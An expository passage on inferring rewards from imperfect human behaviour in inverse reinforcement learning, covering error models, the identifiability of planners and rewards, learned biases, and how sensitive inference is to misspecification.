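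The same problem affects comparisons between groups. If men take the gamble 53 per cent of the time and women 47 per cent, the men may still be more cautious. When the men's preferences vary and the women's don't, the estimates of $\alpha$ are about 0.9 for men and 0.95 for women, which makes the men slightly more cautious even though they gamble more often.

Dominance questions, in which one option is obviously better, help show which kind of noise is present. Bhatia and Loomes note that response noise alone predicts more mistakes on such questions than people make, while preference noise alone predicts none. Neither kind can explain the urn results, in which the median participant picked the worse urn 69 per cent of the time. The first urn is better at every $\alpha$, so preference noise alone would never lead someone to pick the other, and a Boltzmann chooser would pick the better urn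 more than half the time.

Allowing for noise can also help locate a real bias. People often choose one gamble over another but put a higher price on the one they rejected. Loomes and Pogrebna (2016) studied this pattern with a very general model of variable preferences and concluded that circular choices are not its main cause.

### Using several environments or experts

We can also change what the demonstrator's actions lead to. In the earlier cyclist example, the original and shaped rewards predict identical rides while the river path is open. Once we lock it, a cyclist with a beta of 1 sets off along the river on 0.03 per cent of days under the original reward and on 73 per cent under the shaped one.

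Amin and Singh consider a researcher who chooses the environments. If she can set any transition probabilities on a fixed set of states, she can recover the reward as fully as behaviour allows with a number of experiments that grows only logarithmically. If she can only select from a given list, choosing the most informative environment each time is close to the best strategy.

Binary search shows why so few experiments may be enough. Suppose we know which places a person likes most and least, and we set the rewards of those places to 1 and 0. We let her choose between a third place and a lottery with even odds of the best and the worst. If she chooses the third place, its reward is above one half, and we next offer a lottery with a 75 per cent chance of the best. Seven such questions narrow the reward to an interval of width 1/128.

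But this relies on Amin and Singh's assumption that the agent always chooses optimally. Someone who gets one choice in ten wrong will answer all seven questions correctly only 48 per cent of the time, and a single mistake puts the true reward outside the final interval. A systematic bias is worse, because the person gives the same wrong answer when asked again.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, allow Boltzmann errors. They observe two experts with the same reward who act in different environments or have different discount factors. For an expert with policy $\pi$ and soft values $v$, the reward must be

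$$r(s,a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log \pi(a\mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s').$$

Any choice of $v$ gives a valid reward for one expert, but with two experts the right-hand sides must agree for every state and action. This gives $|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|$ linear equations in $2|\mathcal S|$ unknowns, the two experts' values at each state, where $|\mathcal S|$ and $|\mathcal A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. Adding a constant to every reward never changes behaviour, so at most $2|\mathcal S|-1$ of the equations can be independent. Rolland and colleagues prove that the data determine the reward up to a constant exactly when $2|\mathcal S|-1$ of them are independent. A researcher can check this before collecting any data, because it depends only on the transition probabilities and the discount factors.

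The surplus equations can be used to test error models. With ten states and four actions there are 40 equations, and 19 are enough to determine the values. The other 21 must also hold if the assumptions are right. If they fail by more than sampling error allows, either the experts have different rewards, we have the wrong beta or discount factor, or the experts' errors are not Boltzmann errors, but the failure alone does not show which.

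This method can't recover some parts of a reward, however many experts we observe. Rolland and colleagues prove this for any environment with an exogenous variable, such as the weather, that the agent can't affect. Two cyclists who differ only in whether they love or hate sunshine will ride identically, because neither can change the weather.

### A procedure for comparing error models

Before comparing error models, a researcher should write down the probability that each model assigns to whole trajectories, as X and Y did for three junctions. If two models assign the same probabilities to all the trajectories she could observe, she needs a different kind of data to tell them apart. The table shows which models some common kinds of data can distinguish.

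| Data | Can separate | Cannot separate by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated choices | Step errors from persistent differences | Carelessness from a mild preference |
| Demonstrator labels | Differences between people from differences between trips | A lasting taste from a lasting false belief |
| All stakes multiplied | Trembles from Boltzmann errors | Carelessness from a mild preference |
| A bonus of known value on one option | Carelessness from a mild preference | Impatience from a taste |
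| Different delays | Impatience from a taste | A short planning horizon from some false beliefs |
| Different transition probabilities | Shaped rewards from the original | Rewards for things beyond the agent's control |

Labels showing who made each trip can help us tell how long an error lasts. Suppose two-junction trips fit population Y. This could be because 5.3 per cent of people always prefer the scenic road, or because each person is in the mood for scenery on 5.3 per cent of their trips. If we pair trips by the same person, we should see four scenic choices in 2.6 per cent of pairs in the first case and in 0.4 per cent in the second. Without labels, we can only pair trips at random, and both cases give 0.4 per cent.

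An unrecorded factor may also cause correlated choices. If a road closure explains a person's run of scenic routes, strangers who travelled on the same day should have chosen scenic routes too. A personal taste for scenery would not produce that pattern.

Changing the stakes can greatly reduce the data we need. Suppose we double all the rewards. The tremble model predicts no change in either population. Under Boltzmann choice, everyone's log odds double, so the careless half of X chooses F 78 per cent of the time, up from 65, and people in Y follow their own preference 96 per cent of the time. The share of trajectories with one road of each kind falls to 17.7 per cent in X and 7.2 per cent in Y. If we already know the probabilities at the original stakes, about 50 two-junction trajectories would give expected odds of 20 to 1. At the original stakes, we needed 210 three-junction trajectories.

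Adding a bonus to the less popular option can show whether Ben is careless or nearly indifferent. Doubling the stakes can't, because his log odds would double under either explanation. Suppose Ben gets an extra reward of 1 for taking the road. If his gap is 1 and his beta is 0.62, he will choose the river half the time. If his gap is 0.62 and his beta is 1, he will choose it 41 per cent of the time. This test works only if the bonus is worth 1 to him, which is an assumption about his reward.

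When several models remain, the researcher can fit each one to some of the trajectories and compare the probabilities they assign to the rest. She should score whole trajectories. If she scores each junction separately, a model with independent errors will score as well as the correct model for X or Y, because all of them predict F 80 per cent of the time. The correct model scores better when she scores both junctions together, but she needs about 330 held-out trajectories for the expected odds in its favour to reach 20 to 1.

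Repeated choices also limit how well any model can predict. Sifar and Srivastava, in *Limits on Predictability of Risky Choice Behavior*, argue that human preferences are irreducibly noisy and that the precision of recent models is therefore surprising. If people reverse a repeated choice with probability $r$ and their errors are independent, even a model that knew each person's exact probabilities could not predict more than

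$$\frac{1+\sqrt{1-2r}}{2}$$

of their choices. With the 27.5 per cent of reversals in X and Y, that is 83.5 per cent. A model that claims to do better has probably seen some of the answers during fitting, or the choices are not true repetitions.

Birnbaum and Bahra are sceptical of choosing models by how well they fit. They point out that if researchers start from wrong assumptions about parameters, a seriously wrong model can fit better than the one that generated the data. They prefer to test properties that a model must have whatever its parameters, such as never choosing the worse urn except by mistake. For trajectories, one such property is equal numbers of FS and SF, which every model with constant choice probabilities implies. These tests can reject a whole family of models at once, but researchers still have to compare fits to rank the models that remain. *TEMAP2.R* (Birnbaum and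 Quispe-Torreblanca, 2018) provides a free program that fits true-and-error models and tests them by simulation, and *Bayesian methods for analyzing true-and-error models* (Lee, 2023) offers a Bayesian alternative.

Finally, the researcher should check whether her comparison would work on a dataset the size of hers. She generates artificial trajectories from each fitted model in turn, fits all the models to each artificial dataset, and counts how often the comparison selects the right one. For X and Y, she would find that with 210 trajectories it selects the wrong model about one time in nine. The artificial data should also come from models outside the set she is fitting, unlike the simulated drives in the attention study.

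*Note on Birnbaum and Wan (2020)* describes a test of this more demanding kind. The simulated people's error rates depended on their true preferences, which violated an assumption of the fitted true-and-error model. The analysis detected the violation and still correctly distinguished consistent preferences from circular ones, but it underestimated how common a preference was if the people who held it made more errors. In population Y, we would similarly underestimate how many people like the scenic road if those people were more careless than everyone else.

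## Learning the bias from data, and the limit on what behaviour can reveal

The error models compared so far were all specified in advance, but people also make mistakes in ways that nobody has listed. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. A researcher who knows that people underestimate how long tasks take can correct for this, but one who assumes impatience instead may conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night. It would be better to learn the student's planner from data, along with her reward, than to guess her bias.

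Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that, without further assumptions, behaviour cannot determine both the planner and the reward. They also argue that preferring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem.

### One policy, many planners

If a planner $p$ turns the reward function $R$ into the policy $\pi$, we write $p(R) = \pi$ and call the pair $(p, R)$ a decomposition of $\pi$. Armstrong and Mindermann consider a best case in which the researcher knows the environment and the person's entire policy. She can already predict every action, and only has to find the right decomposition.

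Suppose the cyclist always takes the river. At least three decompositions fit:

| Planner | Value of the river | Value of the road | Her choice | Route that is best for her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the better route | 9 | 8 | River | River |
| Anti-rational: takes the worse route | −9 | −8 | River | Road |
| Habit: takes the river whatever it is worth | 0 | 0 | River | Either |

The anti-rational planner $-p$ treats every reward as its opposite, so giving it the negated reward produces the same behaviour as the original planner and reward, $(-p)(-R) = p(R)$. Likewise, negating both beta and the values in Boltzmann choice leaves the probabilities unchanged.

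The habit is compatible with any reward function, and this proves the general theorem. For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward, because a planner can ignore the reward and always return the same policy. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

This limits what anyone who wants to help the cyclist can guarantee. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result from Everitt and colleagues (2017) that, whatever policy a helper adopts, some reward function makes its loss at least half the largest possible loss. For a single choice with rewards between −1 and 1, the largest possible loss is 2. A navigation app that always recommends the river can lose the full 2, while one that tosses a coin can lose at most 1, and no app can guarantee a smaller loss.

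### Why more environments do not help

This ambiguity is worse than the one a perfect demonstrator leaves. With a perfect demonstrator, the planner was fixed and only the reward was uncertain. The zero, doubled and shaped rewards all made the river optimal, so recommending it was safe as long as nothing changed. Now that the planner is uncertain too, one of the possible rewards makes the river the worst recommendation, even for the ride we observed.

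The usual remedy for shaping is to observe the demonstrator in different environments. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) applies it to games, where the learner's behaviour changes the environment the other player faces. But the paper assumes the other player is softly optimal, so her planner is known up to noise.

Without such an assumption, observing the cyclist in new environments still doesn't show which explanation is correct. Suppose we lock the river path, so that the river is worth 0 and the road is still worth 8. The rational cyclist now takes the road. With reversed rewards, the river is worth 0 and the road −8, so the anti-rational cyclist also takes the road. The habit explanation fits too, if the habit is to take the river path when it is open and the road otherwise. No environment can distinguish the rational cyclist from the anti-rational one, because the plan with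 the lowest return under $-R$ is always the plan with the highest return under $R$.

We can also see this without considering particular planners. Any collection of environments is equivalent to one large environment whose state includes a label for the current environment. The cyclist's behaviour across the collection is then a single policy, so the theorem applies to it.

Armstrong and Mindermann compare the result to David Hume's claim that what ought to be doesn't follow from what is. To get from what a person does to what she should have, we need an assumption about how the two are connected, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption.

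### Why simplicity does not select the intended pair

Scientists always have too many explanations for their data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. The intended pair is the one that matches our own judgement of what the person wants and where she goes wrong. Its competitors include three degenerate pairs:

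- a planner that always returns the observed policy, with zero reward
- a greedy planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else
- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the greedy planner's reward negated

The greedy pair is a close relative of the trick of setting each reward equal to the logarithm of the action's probability.

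These degenerate pairs are nearly as simple as the simplest pair that fits the behaviour. Suppose the shortest program that produces a fitting pair is a million bits long. Applying that pair's planner to its reward gives the policy, and a few more lines of code turn the policy into any of the degenerate pairs. If the extra code takes 20 bits, no degenerate pair needs more than 1,000,020 bits.

The proof requires a programming language in which those extra lines are short. Inventing a language that represents the intended pair by a single character would only build the answer into the language. Counting running time as well as length doesn't remove the degenerate pairs either. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that using one degenerate pair in half of the states and another in the rest could still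 meet that requirement.

The intended pair could still be the most probable. A standard simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit. If the intended pair is 1,000 bits longer than the shortest, its probability is negligible. But if it is the shortest, degenerate pairs that are 20 bits longer are each about a million times less probable. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the intended pair is much longer than the shortest.

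They give several reasons. The intended pair has to specify how biased the person is in every situation. In an experiment by Ariely and colleagues (2004), the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and a full account would have to explain why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Cultures and people also differ on what is rational, and even the same person may change her mind, so choosing one of these judgements adds information that isn't in the behaviour. Finally, people have long looked for a simple rule for extracting preferences and haven't found one.

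These reasons show that the intended pair is complex, but human behaviour is complex too. If people do have goals and plan badly for them, the shortest program for their behaviour may already contain the intended pair. The conjecture also requires that no short rule can identify a person's mistakes from their behaviour. That seems plausible, but failing to find such a rule is only weak evidence that none exists.

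The reversed pair is a problem whether or not the conjecture is true. Negating a planner and its reward adds at most a few bits to their description, and a program that minimises costs is as short as one that maximises rewards. Even if the intended pair were simpler than every habit, a preference for simplicity would hardly help to distinguish what a person wants most from what she most wants to avoid.

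### The easy goal inference problem

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano raised the same difficulty in 2015, in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He imagines having unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and then trying to find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. This problem is easy only in the sense that data and computation are not limited, and Christiano considers it wide open.

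Christiano notes that we normally choose models by their accuracy. A perfectly accurate model of a person would let a machine imitate her, including her mistakes. To do better than her, the machine must leave out parts of her behaviour, and the model's accuracy doesn't help determine which ones. Christiano therefore calls the error model "the main affair". He also suspects that the question of what to leave out may have no good answer, because human decisions come from a messy collection of processes and it isn't clear what a perfect version of a person would do.

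He makes an exception for narrow domains, where people are roughly rational and a simple error model is roughly right. He thinks inferring preferences can work for driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city or running a company.

### Training a planner

Shah and colleagues ask how much one can learn about a planner by adding fairly weak assumptions. They assume that the demonstrator plans in the same way in similar environments. This does not rule out the anti-rational planner, so they also assume either that the researcher knows the demonstrator's reward in some tasks or that the demonstrator is close to optimal.

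They represent the planner with a value iteration network, a neural network whose layers imitate value iteration. Value iteration is the standard method of computing values by applying the Bellman equation repeatedly. The network takes a map and a reward function and returns a policy. Because it is differentiable, gradient descent can adjust either its parameters or the reward until its output matches the demonstrator's behaviour.

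When the rewards for some tasks are known, the method first trains the network to turn those rewards into the demonstrator's policies. It then freezes the network and infers the rewards for the remaining tasks. When no rewards are known, the method trains the network to imitate a simulated optimal agent and uses it to make a first estimate of the rewards. It then adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit the demonstrator's behaviour, so the network starts near optimality and moves away only as needed to fit the data.

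The tasks were random grid worlds of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which had a reward or a penalty. Moves sometimes slipped sideways. The researchers simulated an optimal demonstrator and five biased ones:

- a myopic demonstrator, who sees only nearby rewards
- a naive and a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, like the two walkers on their way to lunch
- an overconfident demonstrator, who underestimates the chance of slipping and walks close to penalties
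- an underconfident demonstrator, who overestimates it and makes long detours

They also created a noisy version of each of the six demonstrators, which made Boltzmann choices. The methods received 8,000 policies for each demonstrator. When some rewards were known, 7,000 of the policies came with their rewards, and the method had to infer the rewards for the other 1,000.

### What the trained planners achieved

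To score an inferred reward, the researchers planned optimally for it and measured how much of the maximum possible true reward the plan earned. The table averages their published results over the six noise-free and the six noisy demonstrators.

| Method | Noise-free | Noisy |
|---|---|---|
| Network, assumes an optimal demonstrator | 87% | 47% |
| Network, assumes a Boltzmann demonstrator | 75% | 85% |
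| Network, learns the planner from known rewards | 87% | 92% |
| Network, learns the planner from a near-optimal start | 87% | 86% |
| Exact planner, assumes a nearly optimal demonstrator | 96% | 48% |

For noise-free demonstrators, learning the planner was no better than assuming optimality with the same network. Replacing the network with an exact planner gained nine points, even though the exact planner was the wrong model for five of the six demonstrators. Shah and colleagues conclude that the benefit of learning a bias is small compared with the loss from approximate planning.

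The loss probably arises because the method looks for a reward that makes the network behave like the demonstrator. It can give almost every square its own reward, so it can adjust those rewards to compensate for the network's errors. The resulting reward may work with the network but lead an exact planner to choose poor actions. The network also performed only ten rounds of value iteration, which may be too few to carry information about a reward across a map with walls.

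The results for noisy demonstrators complicate this conclusion. The exact planner did badly with most of them, presumably because it allowed for very little noise, and the learned planners did much better. The comparison doesn't include an exact planner with a realistic amount of noise, which might have done best.

The best evidence for learning biases comes from the noisy hyperbolic discounters. With known rewards, the method scored 98.5 per cent for the naive discounter and 98.8 per cent for the sophisticated one, compared with 77.3 and 74.5 per cent when the network modelled plain Boltzmann choice. The gain on these two came from the known rewards, since starting near optimality gave 75.8 and 77.0 per cent, hardly an improvement.

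The scoring is also somewhat lenient. In these grid worlds, it is often enough to find the best square and stay there, so a method can score well while misjudging the other rewards.

Shah and colleagues also tested how well each planner, together with its inferred rewards, predicted the demonstrator's actions after the walls had moved. These are the results for the optimal demonstrator:

| Method | Actions predicted correctly | Possible reward earned |
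|---|---|---|
| Exact planner | 26% | 98% |
| Learned planner, near-optimal start | 64% | 88% |
| Learned planner, random start | 72% | 3% |

Methods that predicted behaviour better learned worse rewards. Prediction accuracy is low throughout, partly because several actions are often equally good. The method that started with a random planner learned a planner and a reward that together predicted behaviour well, even on new maps, but the reward was useless for optimal planning. We would expect this failure from the theorem and Christiano's argument. The paper oddly gives exactly the same reward score for this method with all 12 demonstrators, but the variant that alternated between training the planner and the rewards also scored close to zero.

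### Restricting the planners

Since behaviour can't break the tie, most methods in this field break it by allowing only certain planners. For example, *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, by Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, uses a family of replanning agents that excludes both the anti-rational planner and the habit.

The family of planners we choose determines in advance which departures from the best plan can count as mistakes. If the cyclist takes the road because she wrongly fears a flood, we can infer that she likes the river only if the family includes planners with false beliefs. Comparing the error models we have listed cannot show whether to include such planners, because a preference for the road can predict the same rides. Similarly, impatience counts as an error if we put it in the planner and as a preference if we put it in the reward.

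Looking inside the planner might settle this. In a poker example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice has a strong hand, but Bob is playing very confidently, and she calls his bet. She may want money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and have concluded from his confidence that he will win. Her action is the same either way, but her calculations differ, so her algorithm might reveal her goal.

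That works only if we know what the parts of the algorithm represent. In a later talk, Armstrong describes an agent whose knowledge and preferences jointly determine its actions. If we erase the labels from a diagram of the agent, we can swap knowledge and preferences and the diagram still fits. Another researcher, Daniel Filan, objected that preference is a richer idea than this, since preferring something makes a person more inclined to choose it. Armstrong agreed that we need a richer one. He thought assumptions about an agent's structure rule out a huge number of possibilities, but not nearly enough.

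### Supplying known rewards

Knowing the rewards lets us rule out the anti-rational planner. If we pay the cyclist to take one route and then pay her to take the other, and she takes the paid route both times, she isn't anti-rational or acting from a fixed habit. But this assumes that the payment was all she cared about on those rides. It also assumes that she plans the same way when nobody pays her, since a planner that is rational on paid rides and anti-rational on the way to work would fit all the data.

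*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach further by leaving out the planner. It trains a model to predict the reward directly from behaviour, using examples of behaviour paired with the true rewards. One network condenses a set of trajectories into a list of numbers, and another uses that list to predict the reward of a given state. The behaviour can be a gesture as well as an attempt at the task, since the model only has to learn what the behaviour indicates about the reward.

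They report near-ceiling scores on Shah and colleagues' benchmark, which suggests that the poor results of 2019 were largely due to the differentiable planner. On simulated robot tasks, they report rewards as accurate as the demonstrations allow, even when the demonstrations are arbitrarily bad. They also prove that, with enough data and under standard assumptions, no method can do better on average if people behave the same way in training and in use.

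That condition matters a great deal. Suppose that 70 per cent of the training cyclists who take the road prefer it by 1, and the other 30 per cent prefer the river by 1 but believe it is flooded. A model trained to minimise squared error predicts the average, a preference for the road of $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$. In a town where the proportions are reversed and most road users are misinformed, the right average is a preference for the river of 0.4. Given the same rides, the model would still predict a preference for the road. The model learns about mistakes from the rewards in its training data, so whoever supplied those rewards has made the normative assumptions.

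### Using what people say

Asking the cyclist what she wants would not get around this limit, because her answers are behaviour too. Christiano's table of everything a person would do includes her answers to every question, and the theorem applies to the whole table. If she says she would have taken the river if not for the flood, most of us would conclude that she likes the river and is misinformed. But an anti-rational speaker would say the reverse of what she wants, and a person can repeat a phrase out of habit.

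Her answer helps only if we assume that people know their own preferences fairly well and usually report them honestly. That is reasonable for a flooded path but less secure for values in general. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people assess their own values differently when the order of the questions changes and partly overlook their own biases.

Still, people constantly judge each other's goals and mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share normative assumptions they didn't learn from observation alone. Armstrong hopes a fairly small set of these assumptions would let a machine use the psychological literature, which already classifies many kinds of behaviour as biases. He also thinks programmers supply such assumptions without noticing. A programmer who corrects a clickbait filter because it removed a good article is adding her own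 values to it, and this works mainly because other people's values are similar to hers.

### Assuming approximate rationality

Starting the network near optimality means assuming that people mostly do what is good for them. In Shah and colleagues' experiment, the average score was 86 per cent with this assumption and 3 per cent without it, but most of the demonstrators were close to optimal. A method that stays near optimality will treat a large and consistent mistake as a preference.

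A weaker version requires people to be rational only in the long run. Abdel Sadek and colleagues study someone who makes the same choice repeatedly and learns from the results. They prove that if her average loss shrinks towards zero, an observer can do almost as well as she does by always predicting that her last action was the best one. For example, if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and her total loss over 10,000 choices is at most 100, the observer's total loss is at most 101, or about 0.01 per choice.

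However, the observer can't learn how good the other actions are, which is also true with a perfect demonstrator. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that for every method of estimating the full reward, there is some learner of this kind for which the error doesn't shrink on average. If the learner instead settles into Boltzmann choice, an observer who knows her beta and the sum of the rewards can work out the reward from how often she takes each action.

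Both results depend on her discovering her mistakes. The cyclist who fears a flood never tries the river path, so she never learns that it is dry. She loses 1 on every ride, so her average loss never falls. An observer who assumes that she is learning will conclude from her steady use of the road that the road is better.

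## What a wrong error model does to the inferred reward

Suppose a demonstrator with a beta of 1 can take a certain reward of 0 or a gamble that gives +3 or −3 with equal probability, and she gambles 91 per cent of the time. The step-by-step model and the trajectory-level approximation both fit her choices perfectly, but they infer different rewards. The step-by-step model infers that gambling itself gives her an extra 2.31 units of reward, the logarithm of 0.91/0.09. The trajectory-level approximation infers no extra reward, because it predicts the same rate of gambling without any.

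The difference matters once someone acts on the inferred reward. Suppose an assistant has to choose for her between a guaranteed 0 and a gamble that pays +1 or −5, which loses 2 on average. If the assistant adds 2.31 for the pleasure of gambling, it values the gamble at 0.31 and takes it. If she has no taste for gambling and just expects to be lucky, she loses an average of 2 each time. If she does enjoy gambling and the assistant ignores this, it picks the 0 and she misses out on only 0.31.

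### When an error model tolerates a mistake

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which mistakes about the demonstrator are harmless. Let $f$ be the planner that the researcher assumes and $g$ the one that the demonstrator uses. If her true reward is $R^*$, we observe the policy $g(R^*)$. With unlimited data, we arrive at a reward $R_H$ that explains this policy under our own assumption:

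$$f(R_H) = g(R^*).$$

They call $f$ robust to $g$ if $R_H$ is always equivalent to $R^*$, $f$ recovers an equivalent reward when $f$ is correct, and $g$ never produces behaviour that is impossible under $f$. They use two standards of equivalence. The weaker standard requires the same policies to be optimal for both rewards, and the stronger requires both rewards to rank all policies in the same order. Both standards apply only to the environment in which we observed the demonstrator.

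If $f$ meets the chosen standard when it is correct, it is robust to $g$ exactly when $g(R) = f(t(R))$ for some transformation $t$ that turns every reward into an equivalent one. In other words, the demonstrator may depart from our model only in ways that the model would explain by an equivalent reward. This gives the following results for the three usual models:

| Assumed model | Departures that leave the optimal policies right | Departures that leave the whole ranking right |
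|---|---|---|
| Optimal choice | None | None |
| Boltzmann choice with ordinary values | Any, if she takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | A different beta |
| Causal entropy (soft values) | No simple description | A different beta |

If we assume the demonstrator is optimal, any error in that assumption can lead us to infer the wrong optimal policies. Perfect behaviour shows only which actions are best, and any other planner would produce a different set of actions for some reward. Boltzmann behaviour also shows how much better the best actions are, so the exact frequencies in a Boltzmann model can be wrong without changing which action we infer to be best.

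### The Boltzmann condition in full

A researcher who assumes Boltzmann choice with ordinary values infers the right optimal policies if and only if the demonstrator's policy $\pi$ meets two conditions in every state, whatever her reward function. She must take each action with positive probability, and

$$\arg\max_a \pi(a\mid s) = \arg\max_a Q^*(s,a),$$

where $Q^*$ is the ordinary value. The actions she takes most often must be exactly the ones with the highest value.

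Suppose the cyclist can also take a bus, worth 2 to her, while the river is worth 9 and the road 8. With probability 0.3 she trembles and picks one of the three uniformly at random, so she takes the river 80 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. This satisfies both conditions. Fitting Boltzmann choice at beta 1 puts the river 2.08 ahead of both alternatives, so we correctly infer that the river is best but wrongly infer that the road and the bus are equally good. If the river path closed and we tossed a coin between the other two, she would lose 3 on average compared with taking the road.

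The cyclist who fears a flood fails the second condition because she usually takes the worse route. A demonstrator who plans with soft values can fail it too. Suppose this demonstrator chooses between a path worth 8.5 and a leg that leads to a fork between two paths worth 8 each. At beta 1 and without discounting, the soft value of the leg is $8 + \log 2 \approx 8.69$, so she takes it 55 per cent of the time. A researcher who fits ordinary values infers that the forked paths are better by 0.19, when they are worse by 0.5. Mistaking one version of Boltzmann choice for the other can therefore reverse the recommendation.

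### Small errors in discounting

The 2023 paper also proves that a wrong discount factor removes the guarantee under either standard of equivalence, in any environment where actions affect what happens next. But neither standard separates slight errors from severe ones, and Skalse and Abate expected a nearly correct discount factor to give nearly correct policies.

Skalse and Abate (2024) returned to the question in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, which measures the distance between two rewards. They first replace each reward with the smallest one that differs from it only by shaping or by changes that leave expected rewards the same. They then scale the results to length 1 and take half the straight-line distance between them. The distance is 0 if the two rewards rank policies identically and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. A small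 distance guarantees that optimising one reward instead of the other can lose only a small share of the possible return.

If the assumed discount factor differs at all from the true one, we can't guarantee a distance below 0.5 by this measure. A distance of 0.5 is a large error. The paper calls it nearly orthogonal, although its formula gives 0.5 for an angle of 60 degrees and 0.71 for a right angle.

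The cause is the shaping ambiguity that made the impatient cyclist hard to advise, and a much smaller mismatch is enough. Suppose a cyclist discounts by 0.9 and we assume 0.89. The road is worth 8, and these two rewards produce identical rides:

| First leg | Second leg | River's value at 0.9 | River's value at 0.89 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 9 | 8.9 |
| −90 | 110 | 9 | 7.9 |

At 0.89, the first reward still favours the river, but the second favours the road. We could make the loss as large as we like by increasing the opposing rewards on the two legs.

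The worst case in this example also requires a large reward. Changing the discount factor by 0.01 changes the river's value by one hundredth of the second leg's reward, so that reward must exceed 100 to reverse an advantage of 1. If we know that no leg is worth more than 20, the river still has the higher value. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible rewards may avoid the problem, but the restricted set must include the true reward. They also point out that estimates of how fast people discount vary fairly widely, so errors far above 0.01 are likely.

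### Small errors in the transition probabilities

The same limit of 0.5 applies if we are wrong about what actions do. Skalse and Abate give the example of a slippery grid where pressing "right" moves the agent right, up and right, or down and right, each with probability one third. The other buttons work in the same way. The reward depends on the direction in which the agent really moves, and these numbers reproduce the example:

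| Actual move | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| Straight right | 1 | −1 |
| Diagonally right | 1 | 2 |
| Straight up or down | 0 | 0 |
| Diagonally left | −1 | −2 |
| Straight left | −1 | 1 |

On the slippery grid, pressing "right" gives an average reward of 1 under both reward functions, since $(-1+2+2)/3 = 1$. Pressing "left" gives −1, and the other two buttons give 0. The two reward functions therefore lead to identical behaviour. On a dry grid, where the agent always moves straight, the first favours going right and the second favours going left. A researcher who watches someone on the slippery grid but believes it is dry will conclude that the person likes moving straight right, even if the true reward function is the second, which penalises that move.

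### Small errors in the observed behaviour

Even with the right model, we have to estimate the demonstrator's policy from a finite number of trajectories. The 2024 paper proves that if a small change in reward always produces a small change in policy, as it does with Boltzmann choice, then a small error in the observed policy can lead to a completely wrong ranking.

When a demonstrator is nearly indifferent, opposite preferences produce almost the same behaviour. At beta 1, a cyclist who prefers the river by 0.01 takes it on 50.25 per cent of days, and one who prefers the road by 0.01 takes the river on 49.75 per cent. The distance between their rewards is 1 because their rankings are opposite, but a few unusual rides would make us confuse the two cyclists.

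Unless we know a cyclist's beta, we can't tell from her choices how much reward she would lose if we chose the wrong route for her. A cyclist who barely cares would lose only 0.01. One with a beta of 0.01 and a preference of 1 also takes the river on 50.25 per cent of days, but would lose 100 times as much. Excluding small rewards doesn't help either, because a large reward can consist almost entirely of shaping, which has no effect on a cyclist's choices.

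### When the reward error stays in proportion

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They measure the human model's error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the extra log loss from predicting the demonstrator's actions with the assumed model instead of the true one.

Their first result is still negative. For any dataset with continuous actions, such as steering angles, there is a demonstrator who differs very little from the assumed model in every state and under every reward, but whose inferred reward is badly wrong. The squared error in the reward's parameters exceeds half the largest squared distance between any two allowed settings. They construct her by changing the model's probabilities only at the exact actions in the dataset. A narrow spike at one steering angle hardly changes the overall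 distribution, but it can change which reward best fits the recorded angles. Hong and colleagues consider such a demonstrator unlikely in practice, since a real person's biases aren't concentrated at the recorded angles.

The positive result assumes that both models are strongly log-concave. This means that the logarithm of each action's probability, as a function of the reward parameters $\theta$, curves downwards at a rate of at least some positive $c$. The expected squared error is then bounded by

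$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\,\mathbb{E}_s\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\,\|\,\tilde\pi)\big],$$

where $\pi^*$ and $\tilde\pi$ are the true and assumed policies under the true reward $\theta^*$, $\tilde\theta$ is the inferred reward, and the average on the right is over the states that the demonstrator visits.

With unlimited data, the true reward fits worse than the inferred one by at most the divergence, because no reward can make the assumed model predict her behaviour better than the true process does. Strong log-concavity means that a reward at distance $d$ from the inferred one fits worse by at least $\tfrac{c}{2}d^2$. So if $d$ is the distance between the true and inferred rewards, $\tfrac{c}{2}d^2$ can't exceed the divergence.

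Let $\theta$ be the river's advantage for the cyclist, with a true value of 1. Boltzmann choice predicts that she takes the river 73.1 per cent of the time, but suppose she does so only 70 per cent of the time. The divergence is 0.0024. If we know that the advantage lies between −3 and 3, $c$ is about 0.045 and the bound on the error is 0.33. The inferred advantage is 0.85, so the actual error is 0.15.

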